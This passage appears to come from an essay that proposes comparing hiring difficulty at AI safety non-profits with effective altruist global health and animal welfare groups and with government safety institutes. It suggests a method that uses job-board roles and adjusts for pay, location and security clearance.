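Effective altruist organisations that work on global health or animal welfare have similar networks and often the same donors, but their programme managers don't need to understand AI. If these organisations have just as much trouble hiring generalists of the same seniority, the need for AI safety knowledge can't be the main cause of the shortage. If they fill such posts easily, effective altruism's networks and culture can't be enough to cause it, and something about AI safety must contribute, such as the context its jobs require or how fast the field has grown.

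The other comparison is with safety bodies founded by people outside effective altruism, such as government institutes and some university centres. If these struggle as much to hire generalists as the non-profits do, neither networks nor culture is likely to be the main cause.

The 80,000 Hours job board advertises jobs at all three kinds of employer, so a researcher could pick matching jobs, say 20 head of operations roles for each kind, and ask the employers how long they took to fill them and how many finalists they would have been happy to hire. The researcher would need to adjust the answers for pay, location and size, and for the security clearance that may delay a government institute's offers. The groups also overlap, since people from effective altruism have joined government institutes and some AI safety non-profits recruit from global health charities. It would therefore be better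 to classify each organisation by where its founders and hiring managers came from than by what it calls itself.
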